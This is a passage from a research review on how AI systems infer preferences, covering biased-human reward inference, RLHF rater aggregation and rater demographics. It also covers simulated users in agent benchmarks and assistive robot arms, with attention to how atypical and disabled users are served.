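They tested the relationship on simulated people with biases. In three grid worlds, the people underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, or cared too little about the future. In Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. In each case, the error in the inferred reward rose with the divergence, and small divergences never produced large errors.

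The same was true in a test with real players. The researchers recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow enough for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The system's estimate of where the players were trying to land steadily improved as the researchers moved the assumed policy from near-optimal play toward the human one.

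These experiments provide stronger evidence than the theorem does that ordinary biases do limited harm, because the theorem's bounds can be very loose. For mistaken beliefs about what actions lead to, Hong and colleagues show that the divergence is at most 2|A|R/(1 − γ)² times the size of the mistake, where |A| is the number of actions, R is the largest reward and γ is the weight on future rewards. In their grid worlds, with five actions, rewards of up to 4 and γ = 0.98, that multiplier is 100,000.

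### The guarantee belongs to the individual

The divergence in the second theorem's formula measures how far the assumed policy is from one particular person's policy, so a model that is good on average gives an atypical person a weaker guarantee. Hong and colleagues don't draw this conclusion.

Suppose c = 2, so that the limit on the expected squared error equals the divergence. If the divergence is 0.01 nats for 99% of people and 1 nat for the other 1%, the average is about 0.02 nats. A developer could report that average as evidence that the model is accurate. But the limit for the atypical 1% is 1, 100 times the limit for everyone else. Their actual error could still be small, since the theorem only limits how large it can be.

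The guarantee is useless in the ramp example. If the person is indifferent to the park but can use only the ramp, the system's model gives their choice a probability of 4.7%, so the divergence is about 3.05 nats. The theorem doesn't apply here, because someone with only one route behaves the same way however much they like the park, but the short argument above still does, because it needs only the assumed policy to be log-concave. If the park's value can lie anywhere from 0 to 6, c is about 0.045 and the argument limits the squared error to 135, but the squared error on that scale can't exceed 36 anyway.

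The experiment with real players can't show how much the error varied between individuals, because the researchers combined all ten people's games into a single policy. Chatbot developers who fit one reward model to many raters' pooled judgments also lose this information. Testing the idea would require a separate estimate for each person and an independent way to find out what that person wanted.

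### When almost any reward is possible

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that the Boltzmann-rational model tolerates several kinds of misspecification, but not mistakes about what actions lead to or how much weight the person gives to the future. However small such a mistake is, there is no guarantee that the error in the inferred reward will stay under any limit below 0.5 on the paper's scale from 0 to 1. Skalse and Abate describe an error of 0.5 as very large.

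An invented example shows how a tiny mistake can matter so much. Suppose someone who takes the ramp has a 50% chance of meeting a friend there. If meeting the friend is worth +1,000 to them and missing the friend is worth −1,000, the two values cancel out, and this person chooses routes just like someone who doesn't care about the friend at all. If the chance were 51%, the same feelings would make the ramp worth 20 more. A system that has the chance slightly wrong can therefore confuse two people who want very different things.

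These results are consistent with the encouraging theorem from Hong and colleagues, who assumed that only one reward function fits best and tested problems with a single unknown number. Skalse and Abate allow every possible reward function, including strange ones like the friend example. They also prove that small differences in behavior can lead to large errors, but note that the proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which they consider unlikely in practice.

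Developers can make inference more robust by considering only a few plausible rewards, but then they have to know in advance what might matter to people. If the list includes travel time and scenery but leaves out steep slopes, the system has to attribute a wheelchair user's detour around a hill to a taste for scenery.

A system could also keep track of every possibility the evidence leaves open. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how an observer who is unsure how an AI agent understands the world can work out the range of actions the agent might take in a new situation. With the flat new route, this approach would leave both routes possible, so the system would have a good reason to ask the person.

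### When unusual behavior is more informative

A person's irrationality can make it easier to infer what they want. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with biases such as short-sightedness, optimism and an exaggerated sense of control. They gave the system inferring each person's reward the correct model of that person's bias, then measured how much it learned. In small random decision problems, every bias except a distorted view of gains and losses was more informative than perfect rationality at some strength.

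This happens because a biased person's behavior can vary more with what they want. In a driving simulation, the driver had one of four reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars under all four, so watching this driver gave the system only 0.004 nats of information about the reward function. A driver who planned three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. Watching this second driver gave the system 0.696 nats, about half of what it needed to identify the reward function with certainty.

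Random mistakes can be informative too. A perfectly rational person who can use both routes takes the ramp every time, whether the park is worth 4 or 6 to them. A Boltzmann-rational person with β = 1 takes it 73% of the time if the park is worth 4 and 95% of the time if it is worth 6, so a system that watches them for long enough can infer which value is correct.

The benefit depends on having the right model. When Chan and colleagues used the Boltzmann-rational model for people with other biases, the results could be worse than if the system had ignored their behavior and kept its initial guess. In one grid, a short-sighted person went to a nearby reward because they hadn't looked far enough ahead to notice a larger one. The system inferred that the nearby reward was almost as good.

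An approximate model of a person's biases can still help. In many cases, a system that knew the type of bias but not its strength inferred what the person wanted much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. Mistaking one form of short-sightedness for another also did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether. These tests all used simulated people, because a real person's reward function isn't known and so can't be compared with what the system inferred.

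The same lesson probably applies to people who aren't irrational. The man in Delft who reversed his mobility scooter in the road was backing up to take a run at a high curb. A system that modeled how scooters get over curbs could have inferred from this exactly where he wanted to go, but one that modeled him as a pedestrian might have inferred that he had changed his mind.

### People who are still learning

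Someone who has just started using a wheelchair may take poor routes because they don't yet know the good ones. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, asked what an observer can infer about the preferences of a person who is still learning what works.

They first considered learners whose average loss per decision, compared with always making the best choice, shrinks toward zero. An observer can do nearly as well as such a learner by assuming that the learner's latest choice was the best one. But no method can reliably recover how much the learner values each option. If a person settles on the ramp, an observer can tell that it is their best route, but not how much better it is than the alternatives. A system needs to know the size of that difference to predict what the person will do when a new route opens.

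The observer can do better if the learner keeps making Boltzmann-style mistakes while their understanding of the rewards improves. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the observer can then estimate the full reward function from how often the learner chooses each option, with an average error that shrinks over time. This result also requires that the observer knows β and that the learner could really choose every option in the model.

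### Asking about what the data leave out

Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, replaced the single β with a separate one for each feature of a task. In their example, a person teaches a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, so the cup's distance from a laptop varies between demonstrations. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy to attend to it, because in the model a near-zero weight on that feature and a near-zero β for it would produce the same behavior.

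The method looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is unsure about and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, demonstrations that followed such an explanation raised the quality of the learned reward by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1. Further demonstrations lowered it by 0.018 when people had no guidance, and by 0.016 when they had first watched the robot perform the task. These effects are small. The explanation also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature by itself from real people's demonstrations.

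A robot using this method would probably not ask the wheelchair user about the ramp, because the method treats a feature that hardly varies as something the person deliberately controls, and this person goes through the park every time. To catch this error, the robot would also have to ask about behavior that never changes, at least when it has no evidence that the person had a choice.

The method could also overlook the needs of atypical people. To keep the robot from asking about irrelevant features, Merker and colleagues had a language model select the ones a typical human would consider necessary for the task. In their test, this correctly removed distractions such as a fork and an apple. But if someone has an unusual need, such as keeping the cup within reach of their one working hand, the same filter could remove it before the robot can ask.

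## Language models: whose judgments train them and whom simulated users resemble

Chatbot developers can ask raters which of two answers is better, instead of inferring people's preferences from the routes they take. But developers usually combine many raters' choices into one reward model, so a person's influence depends on whether they were asked and how many other raters agree with them.

### From many choices to one reward

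The usual formula for this is the Bradley-Terry model, which is the Boltzmann-rational model for two options with β set to 1:

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

Here r(a) is the reward model's score for answer a. Developers adjust the scores to minimize the average log loss on the raters' choices. If 80% of raters prefer a to b, the loss is lowest when r(a) exceeds r(b) by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

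Developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before. This step can greatly exaggerate the majority's lead. If the chatbot was equally likely to give either answer before this training, the best policy under this objective gives answer a with odds of exp(1.39/λ) to 1, where λ is the strength of the penalty. With λ = 0.1, the odds are 4¹⁰, or about a million to one. Real training may stop well short of this, but it still shifts the chatbot toward the majority's answer.

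### A mild preference against a large loss

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. The company asks its customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Most customers have high incomes and would rather see something else, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less. This helps most students slightly but hurts those who need the grant to afford college.

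Suppose that 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% gain 50 units. Mentioning it raises average utility by 9.2 units (0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1). But 80% of raters choose the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer 1.39 higher. The scores would be the same even if the low-income students gained 5,000 units, because raters report only which answer they prefer, not by how much.

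Inconsistent choices help the minority a little. If students choose as the Boltzmann-rational model predicts, high-income students pick the answer without the grant only 73% of the time, because they hardly care, while low-income students almost always pick the other answer. The answer without the grant still wins, with 58% of all choices, and would lose only if the majority's preference were weaker than about 0.51 units. We can therefore learn from comparisons that a preference is weak, but we can't use them to tell a strong preference from an overwhelming one.

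### A voting rule nobody chose

Siththaranjan and colleagues call a student's income "hidden context", meaning something that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. They prove that, with unlimited data and every pair of answers compared equally often, the reward model ranks answers by their Borda count. This is a voting rule that scores an answer by the average share of raters who prefer it to each alternative.

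The Borda count can select a different answer from majority rule. Suppose 60% of the students have high incomes, and the chatbot could leave out the grant, mention it in one sentence or describe it at length. High-income students always prefer the shorter treatment. Low-income students like the single sentence best and the answer without the grant least. Majority rule therefore selects the answer without the grant, while the Borda count selects the one with a single sentence.

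| Answer | Preferred to the other two by | Average |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | 60% (one sentence), 60% (long description) | 60% |
| One sentence | 40% (no mention), 100% (long description) | 70% |
| Long description | 40% (no mention), 0% (one sentence) | 20% |

The answer with a single sentence about the grant wins, although 60% of students would prefer no mention of it. If the developers had left out the long description, which no student likes best, the answer without the grant would have won by 60 to 40. Whether low-income students hear about the grant could therefore depend on which other answers happened to be in the data.

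The method ranks answers by average utility when disagreement is just noise that affects every answer in the same way, but it can fail when one answer matters a great deal to a few people. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover this ranking from comparisons alone, so developers would need other information, such as how strongly raters feel. They would also have to decide how much to trust that information, since catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

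Their own method gives each answer a range of possible scores instead of one, which can reveal that raters disagree. They tested it on a dataset in which some raters judged helpfulness and others judged harmlessness. In one version of the method, the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the two were combined. Developers can infer from the lower figure that something is missing from the model's input, but not which raters disagree or who has more to lose.

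### Training for the worst-served group of raters

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, propose learning a separate reward for each group of raters and training the chatbot to please whichever group it currently serves worst:

max over π of min over u of F_u(π)

Here π is the chatbot's policy and F_u is its expected reward for group u, minus the usual penalty for changing too much. This resembles training a detector for its worst-off group, but developers don't need to know who belongs to which group. An algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best fits their choices. It then refits each model to the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing.

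In one experiment, a single reward model fitted to two equally large groups with different tastes predicted the first group's choices with 66.8% accuracy and the second's with 70.4%. When the first group was ten times as large as the second, accuracy was 71.6% for the majority and 42% for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

They then trained chatbots and measured how often each group would prefer the new chatbot's answers to the original model's. With a single reward and a ten-to-one majority, this win rate was 45 to 46% for the minority in all three pairs of groups. Max-min training raised it to between 56% and 60%, while the majority's win rate was at most about one point below the best result from a single reward. With only 50 test prompts, any one of these figures could be off by about 14 points, so the consistency across the three pairs is better evidence than the size of any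 one gain.

Max-min training has drawbacks beyond the need to fit several reward models. Developers have to choose the number of groups in advance, and a rater who fits none of them joins the nearest one, where the majority can outvote them. The method also requires comparing rewards between groups, but the raters' comparisons used to fit the reward models don't put those rewards on a common scale. Adding 5 to every score in one group's reward model changes none of its predictions, yet it could change which group counts as worst served. Someone has to choose the scale, and that choice is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense.

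GPT-4 simulated the raters in these larger experiments, using written descriptions of what each group liked, and the algorithm sorted all of them correctly. Real groups are less uniform. In *Passable for Whom?*, for example, users of the same mobility aid disagreed with one another.

### Who the raters are

Neither method helps people whom nobody asks for their judgments. Two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published tables describing their early raters. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the raters who trained InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes two groups who worked for Anthropic.

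| | OpenAI | Anthropic, general workers | Anthropic, select workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the table | 19 | 115 | 28 |
| Under 35 | 74% | 25% | 46% |
| 55 or over | 5% | 16% | 0% |
| Reported no disability | No question | 92% | 89% |

One of Anthropic's 28 select workers reported difficulty walking and one reported difficulty seeing, so a single person's preferences could represent those of everyone with a given disability.

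OpenAI also screened applicants partly by how well their rankings matched those of its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement. This helps remove careless raters but can also remove atypical ones. A careful rater whose needs led them to disagree with the researchers on one comparison in three would score 67% and might not be hired.

Other early documents acknowledge similar gaps. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), also from OpenAI, argues that raters should include members of the groups a model will affect, but reports that its own raters were more likely to be White and American. Google's *LaMDA* (2022) reports that too many of its raters were aged 25 to 34 and warns that they might not reflect its users. These tables don't show who rates the models of 2026. The review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) relies on the InstructGPT paper for its account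 and notes that OpenAI doesn't disclose many details.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a much broader group of 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models and rate their answers. The group was still disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all spoke English. The standard demographic questions included age, ethnicity and religion but not disability.

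To test whether it matters who decides, they used the ratings to simulate different samples of raters choosing their favorite of the 21 models, then measured how much other people liked that model. When 100 White Americans chose, average ratings across the US sample tended to be higher than when a representative 100 chose, but people who weren't White were worse off. A developer who checked only the average would have preferred the less representative panel.

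Broader recruitment doesn't remove disagreement. The most popular model among Americans had only a 45% chance of being someone's first choice when shown alongside three others.

### Can a language model judge on disabled people's behalf?

Developers can save money by using language models as raters, so it matters whether the models judge as the people affected would. Most of the recent evidence on disability concerns offensive language. *Beyond Keywords* (2025) found that models were up to four times as likely as human annotators to label speech as explicit or as promoting stigma against autism. The models often misread neutral or positive statements by autistic people. A reward model trained on such labels could teach a chatbot to avoid language that some autistic people use to describe themselves.

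*Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) tested models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on language hostile to autistic people. The models' average agreement with human annotators was barely above chance (kappa = 0.091).

Larger models may do better. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, asked disabled participants to compare GPT-4o's comments on ableist language with comments by trained members of the disability community. Participants agreed equally with both and preferred GPT-4o's for their consistent, accessible style, although they valued the emotional depth of the human comments. This result doesn't contradict the other two, because explaining why a phrase is offensive is a different task from labeling it, but it is evidence against assuming that language models will always judge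 ableist language poorly.

Developers can find disabled raters. *Disability Across Cultures* (2025) recruited 130 disabled people in the US and 45 in India to rate comments for toxicity and ableism.

### Simulated shoppers and real ones

A language model can play the customer as well as the judge. Seshadri and colleagues tested how well this works on 18 of the 115 retail tasks in τ-Bench. To choose them, they ran all 115 tasks five times with GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, as both the agent and the simulated user. They sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty by number of successes, from zero to five, and picked three from each level. Real people then replaced the simulated user, while GPT-4o remained the agent. Each person completed four tasks, and most groups of participants had about 40 people.

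To compare simulated users with real ones, they calculated a calibration error:

calibration error = Σ w_i |h_i − s_i|

Here h_i is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, s_i is its success rate with simulated users, and w_i is the share of the human conversations at that level. The error would be zero if the two success rates were equal at every level.

The main comparison was between White Americans who said they mostly used Standard American English and Black Americans who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

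| Age | Success, Standard | Success, AAVE | Calibration error, Standard | Calibration error, AAVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 49.2% | 41.0% | 13.0 | 18.9 |
| 35–54 | 52.2% | 39.9% | 11.3 | 21.6 |
| 55 and over | 52.1% | 33.4% | 14.5 | 20.5 |
| All | 50.6% | 39.4% | 11.7 | 20.3 |

The overall 11.2-point gap remained highly significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 or over, at nearly 19 points. But only 22 AAVE speakers in that age group took part, so their measured success rate could be off by at least 10 points.

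Simulated users succeeded in 50.0% of runs on these 18 tasks, almost the same rate as speakers of Standard English. The calibration error for those speakers is still 11.7 points, but overestimates and underestimates at different levels cancel out in the average, so a developer looking only at averages might conclude that the simulation was excellent for them. For AAVE speakers, at least 10.6 of the 20.3 points of calibration error come from their lower average success.

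Part of the error for both groups comes from how the researchers chose the tasks. If simulated users succeed at a task 20% of the time, they will still fail all five runs about a third of the time (0.8⁵), and the task will be classed among the hardest. In a second set of runs, the hardest tasks would probably have looked a little easier and the easiest a little harder, so simulated users would have shown some calibration error even against themselves. This affects both groups alike, so it explains little of the difference between them.

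It is unclear how much of the success gap is due to dialect, because all the Standard English speakers were White and all the AAVE speakers were Black, and the groups may have differed in other ways that affected the results. Participants were also acting out someone else's order, and might have explained their own more clearly. The most noticeable difference was in argument errors, where the agent takes the right kind of action but gets a detail wrong, such as which item to exchange. These occurred in 39.0% of tasks with AAVE speakers and 25.2% with Standard English speakers.

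The pattern didn't extend clearly to other countries. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded in 46.2% of tasks with Indians, 43.5% with Kenyans and 43.7% with Nigerians. None of the differences between countries was significant. The calibration error was as high for Indians as for young AAVE speakers, at 18.9.

### Do newer models make better users?

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on all 165 τ-Bench tasks. Its index averages how closely a simulator matches people in style, behavior, success rates and feedback, with 100 as a perfect match. People scored 92.7 when compared with one another. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and GPT-5.1 scored 73.5. The simulators were too cooperative and too alike. They gave all their information at the start, and when the agent made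 a mistake, they quietly changed course, whereas a person might have objected.

More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. The calibration error for success rates was 9.6 points for GPT-4o and 17.2 for GPT-5.1. Even between different groups of people doing the same tasks, it was 8.1. Zhou and colleagues group tasks by difficulty differently from Seshadri, so the two sets of errors aren't directly comparable.

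The behavior scores also compare each simulator with the average of all participants, so a simulator could score well by resembling the majority and still be a poor stand-in for AAVE speakers or older people.

Training a model specifically to play users may help. *MIMESIS* (2026) trained a small model on human conversations and 13 realistic patterns of behavior. When tested with nine unfamiliar simulated users, agents that had practiced with this model outperformed agents that had practiced with GPT-5.5. Because the test users were also language models, this is good evidence that the agents could cope with a wider range of simulated users, but weaker evidence that they would serve real people better.

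This evidence doesn't show whether Seshadri's dialect gap would persist with a current agent. A more capable agent might understand an unfamiliar phrase or ask about it, which could shrink the gap. Success rates could also rise for everyone while the gap remains. Repeating the study with a 2026 agent would test this.

### One voice for a whole group

One drawback of telling the simulator whom to play is that a language model may then produce much the same person every time, flattening the differences within the group. De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, gave models 100 excerpts from recorded conversations and had them write the next turn. All the models used fewer features of the dialect than the real speakers did, and their turns were relatively uniform. Gemini 2.5 Flash used the dialect least and varied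 least when it reasoned before answering.

Earlier studies reviewed in *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) suggest that models default to standard English, and that when they attempt the dialect, they often make grammatical errors and reinforce stereotypes. So asking a model for more dialect could produce a caricature instead of a realistic range of speakers.

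Training on raters' choices may contribute to this. Bai and colleagues observed that their models' outputs became much less varied after such training, as one would expect if the training turns a modest majority preference into near certainty. That can be useful in an assistant, but a simulator must reproduce the minority's behavior as often as it occurs.

Flattening can hide failures even when the simulator imitates the right group. Suppose 60% of AAVE speakers write almost standard English, and an agent succeeds with 55% of them but only 15% of the rest. The agent's success rate for the whole group is 39%, but testing it with a simulator that imitates only the speakers who write almost standard English would give 55%.

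Seshadri and colleagues tried two simple changes to the simulator's instructions. Telling simulated users to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for AAVE speakers but raised it by 2.4 for Standard English speakers. Giving simulated users a local name and city reduced the error by 7.9 points for Indians but raised it by 8.6 for Kenyans. Developers therefore need data from each group to tell whether such a change has helped.

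### When practice with simulated users hides the gap

Training an agent with simulated users is riskier than only testing it with them, because the agent adapts to their habits. Suppose an agent asks customers to confirm which water bottle they want before it makes an exchange. If simulated users always describe the bottle exactly, the question never prevents a mistake and only lengthens the conversation. Training that rewards short, successful conversations will teach the agent to stop asking, and a real customer who writes "the other bottle" may then get the wrong one.

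Suppose this kind of training raises success with simulated users from 50% to 70%. With real people, it might raise success from 51% to 64% for Standard English speakers and from 39% to 42% for AAVE speakers. The benchmark would show a 20-point improvement and both groups would be better off, but the gap between the groups would grow from 12 points to 22. This training gives no weight to errors that affect people the simulator never imitates, whereas an average loss gives at least a small weight to a rare group's errors.

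The benchmark could also point developers to the wrong repairs. The researchers examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the simulated failures but only 24.5% of those with people, where they more often blamed the user for being unclear or leaving something out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on the agent's execution and might never teach it to handle an unclear request.

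Making simulated users less helpful doesn't automatically fix this. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026) compared agents trained with strong simulated users and agents trained with weak ones. In one setting, the performance of agents trained with weak users dropped less when they went from strong users to weak ones, but only because they had done worse with strong users.

Developers can find a gap like the one Seshadri reported by testing each new version of an agent with real people and reporting the results by group. They would need about 306 conversations with each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 50.6% and 39.4%, or somewhat more if each person has several conversations.

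## Assistance systems that meet a person their model does not fit

A robot arm can help someone with limited hand function to eat, drink or open a drawer, but it first has to work out what they are reaching for, sometimes from only a few joystick movements. If its model of how people use a joystick doesn't fit this person, the arm may reach for the wrong object, or wait so long for clearer evidence that it is little help.

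### The assistance game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe such situations as a game with two players, a human and a robot. Researchers now usually call it an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on what the human wants (θ). The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a belief b(θ), which gives a probability to each possibility. When the human takes action a in situation s, the robot updates its belief:

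new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(a | s, θ)

The last term is the human model, which gives the chance that a person who wants θ would take that action. The robot then chooses the action it expects to bring the most reward, watches what the human does next, and updates again.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person and a robot could agree on their strategies in advance, they could act optimally together even if the robot chose its actions using only the current situation and its belief about what the person wants. Such a robot doesn't need a record of what the person did. But without one, it can't go back and reinterpret the person's actions if its model of the person was wrong.

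The game also gives the human a reason to teach the robot. In the paper's example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 50 paperclips and 50 staples or 90 of one kind. A person who values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48 would make two paperclips if acting alone. A robot that saw this would infer a stronger preference than the person has and make 90 more paperclips, worth 46.8, although 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the person loses 0.04 on their own two items but gains 3.2 from the robot's. People who don't know how the robot interprets their actions, or can't take the informative action, miss out on this gain.

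Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a faster way to solve the game. Their method doesn't require the human to be rational, but someone still has to supply a model of how the person behaves.

### A user with a tremor

In an invented example, a person with a tremor steers a robot arm toward a cup on the left or a bowl on the right. The system starts with even odds and takes over once one object reaches a 95% probability. Its standard model assumes that 90% of joystick pushes go toward the object the person wants, so each push multiplies the odds of the object it goes toward by 9. Because of the tremor, only 60% of this person's pushes go toward the object they want, so a model fitted to them would multiply the odds by only 1.5.

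| | Steady user, standard model | User with tremor, standard model | User with tremor, fitted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead in pushes needed to take over | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Average number of pushes before that | 2.4 | 3.8 | 37 |
| Chance of choosing the wrong object | 1.2% | 31% | 3.8% |

With the standard model, the arm helps quickly but chooses the wrong object almost a third of the time. The fitted model is much more accurate, but the person has to make about 15 times as many pushes as a steady user before getting any help.

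The choice of model also determines how the system treats a correction. Suppose the arm heads for the bowl by mistake and the person pushes left. Under the standard model, one push cuts the odds on the bowl from 81 to 1 to 9 to 1, and the arm stops. The fitted model treats many such pushes as tremor. To move from a 95% probability for the bowl to 95% for the cup, it needs 16 more pushes left than right, which would take this person 80 pushes on average. The same would happen if they had wanted the bowl and then changed their mind. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes this trade-off in shared control generally, noting that relying more on the assistive controller reduces noise but can suppress real changes of intent.

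*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) observes that users often can't tell that a robot arm has inferred the wrong goal until it has moved well off course, and then they need to make large corrections. It proposes making the arm's early movements show the inferred goal, so that users can correct it sooner.

Real systems receive more information than a choice of left or right, and they can filter out some kinds of shaking. *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics* (Gopinath, Jain and Argall, 2016) averages commands over 0.6 seconds. A tremor of five cycles per second completes three cycles in that time, so it would mostly cancel out, but slower or irregular errors would not.

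Their system blends the user's command u_h with the robot's own command u_r:

u = (1 − α) u_h + α u_r

The robot's share, α, rises with its confidence in the inferred goal:

c = w₁(u_h · u_r) + w₂e^(−d)

The first term is large when the two commands point the same way, and the second is large when the distance d between the hand and the object is small. The weights w₁ and w₂ depend on the task. Someone whose commands often point the wrong way therefore gets less help, at least until the hand is near the object.

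Limited controls make the problem worse. *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (2020) notes that the more severe a person's motor impairment, the more limited the interfaces they can use, and the less their commands reveal about what they want.

### Trained with one partner, tested with real people

In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) tested what happens when an agent's training partner doesn't behave like a person. They used a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and score points by serving onion soup. Some agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents. Others trained with a human model that learned to imitate people from about 16 recorded games between human players in each of five kitchens.

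The researchers then paired each of 60 people with one of three agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the other two. It did best in three kitchens and about as well as the better of the other two agents in the remaining two kitchens, where the human model imitated people poorly. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the other agents usually acted as if traffic would flow in one direction, and they kept colliding with their human partners until the humans gave way.

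People adapt during these tests, and Carroll and colleagues suggest this is why the gap between agents was smaller with real people than in simulation. A good score can therefore hide how much of the adjusting the person did, and someone with slow or limited movement may be less able to adjust.

The human model's training data also left out the players who might have needed the most help. The researchers removed games with very low scores, roughly those below what one person could achieve alone, which in the smallest kitchen meant fewer than 11 soups. This is a reasonable way to exclude people who weren't trying, but it would also exclude someone who was trying and found the controls difficult.

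Training with a wider range of partners helps only if some of them differ in the way the new person does. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and uses only tomatoes. An agent that had practiced with a varied pool of high-scoring partners still added onions, which made the soups worthless. In *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), 25 people played with four agents, including one that had learned from partners with deliberately different conventions. Only that agent beat the average score people achieved with an expert human partner. The evidence is weak (p = 0.045) and would not be statistically significant after correcting for testing four agents.

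### AssistanceZero and the house builders

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied the assistance game to a much harder problem, in which a person builds a house in the video game Minecraft while an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. The assistant's neural network predicts the finished house and the person's next action, and a search procedure uses these predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

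The team compared eight human models. Two of them treated people as close to optimal, and the assistants that trained with these two performed worst. One of the two approximated the Boltzmann-rational model. This model finished 79% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. Its log loss in predicting real people's actions was 12.23. If that figure is in nats, as is usual, guessing at random among the game's 20,000 or so actions would have done better, at about 9.9.

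The best assistants came from models that combined imitation of people playing Minecraft with planning. The chosen model had a log loss of 1.98 and built houses about as fast as people did. But its human data came from only 18 sessions with five people, four of whom had played the game before.

In the final test, 16 people each built one house five times, first for practice and then alone and with three assistants in varying order. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that imitated a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone.

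Participants were impressed by how the assistant learned from corrections. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, it removed the others. But if a person broke a block by accident, the assistant might treat that as a correction too and remove similar blocks. Sixteen participants are enough to show that the method can help users who resemble its training partners, but the study didn't test users who make many unintended actions.

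Laidlaw and colleagues propose extending the method to chatbots by having a language model play the human. The assistant would then train with a simulated user, and could be unprepared for the people whom today's simulated users represent poorly.

### Users with and without motor impairments

The studies above show that the training partner matters, but they provide little evidence about disabled users. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) compared 8 people with spinal cord injuries and 12 uninjured people. Participants did household tasks, such as scooping cereal, with a robot arm they controlled using a joystick, switches around the head and a straw operated by sipping and puffing. The arm gave no assistance. The aim was to find signals in the commands that a future system could use to detect when someone needs help.

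The two groups gave commands in broadly similar ways, except for how often they gave them with the joystick. The groups differed significantly in how difficult they found the joystick and in how smoothly the arm moved. The table shows how strongly several measures correlated with the difficulty people reported. A correlation of 0 means no relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

| Measure | Spinal cord injury | Uninjured |
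|---|---|---|
| Frequency of commands | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Number of switches between control modes | 0.26 | 0.49 |
| Smoothness of commands | −0.37 | −0.48 |
| Smoothness of the arm's path | −0.47 | −0.65 |
| Time taken | 0.29 | 0.55 |

Every measure predicted difficulty less well in the injured group. Mode switches accounted for about 24% of the variation in difficulty among uninjured people but only 7% among injured people. A system that learned from uninjured volunteers when to offer help could miss many moments when an injured user needs it. But the comparison involved few people, and the injured participants were older, averaging 45 years old against 27.

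Nejati Javaremi and Argall suggest that a system could treat frequent, jerky commands as a cue to give more assistance. In the blending system described earlier, jerky commands could reduce assistance, because they lower the system's confidence in its estimate of the person's goal. Designers have to decide which response takes priority, and a person with a tremor could get too much help from one system and too little from another.

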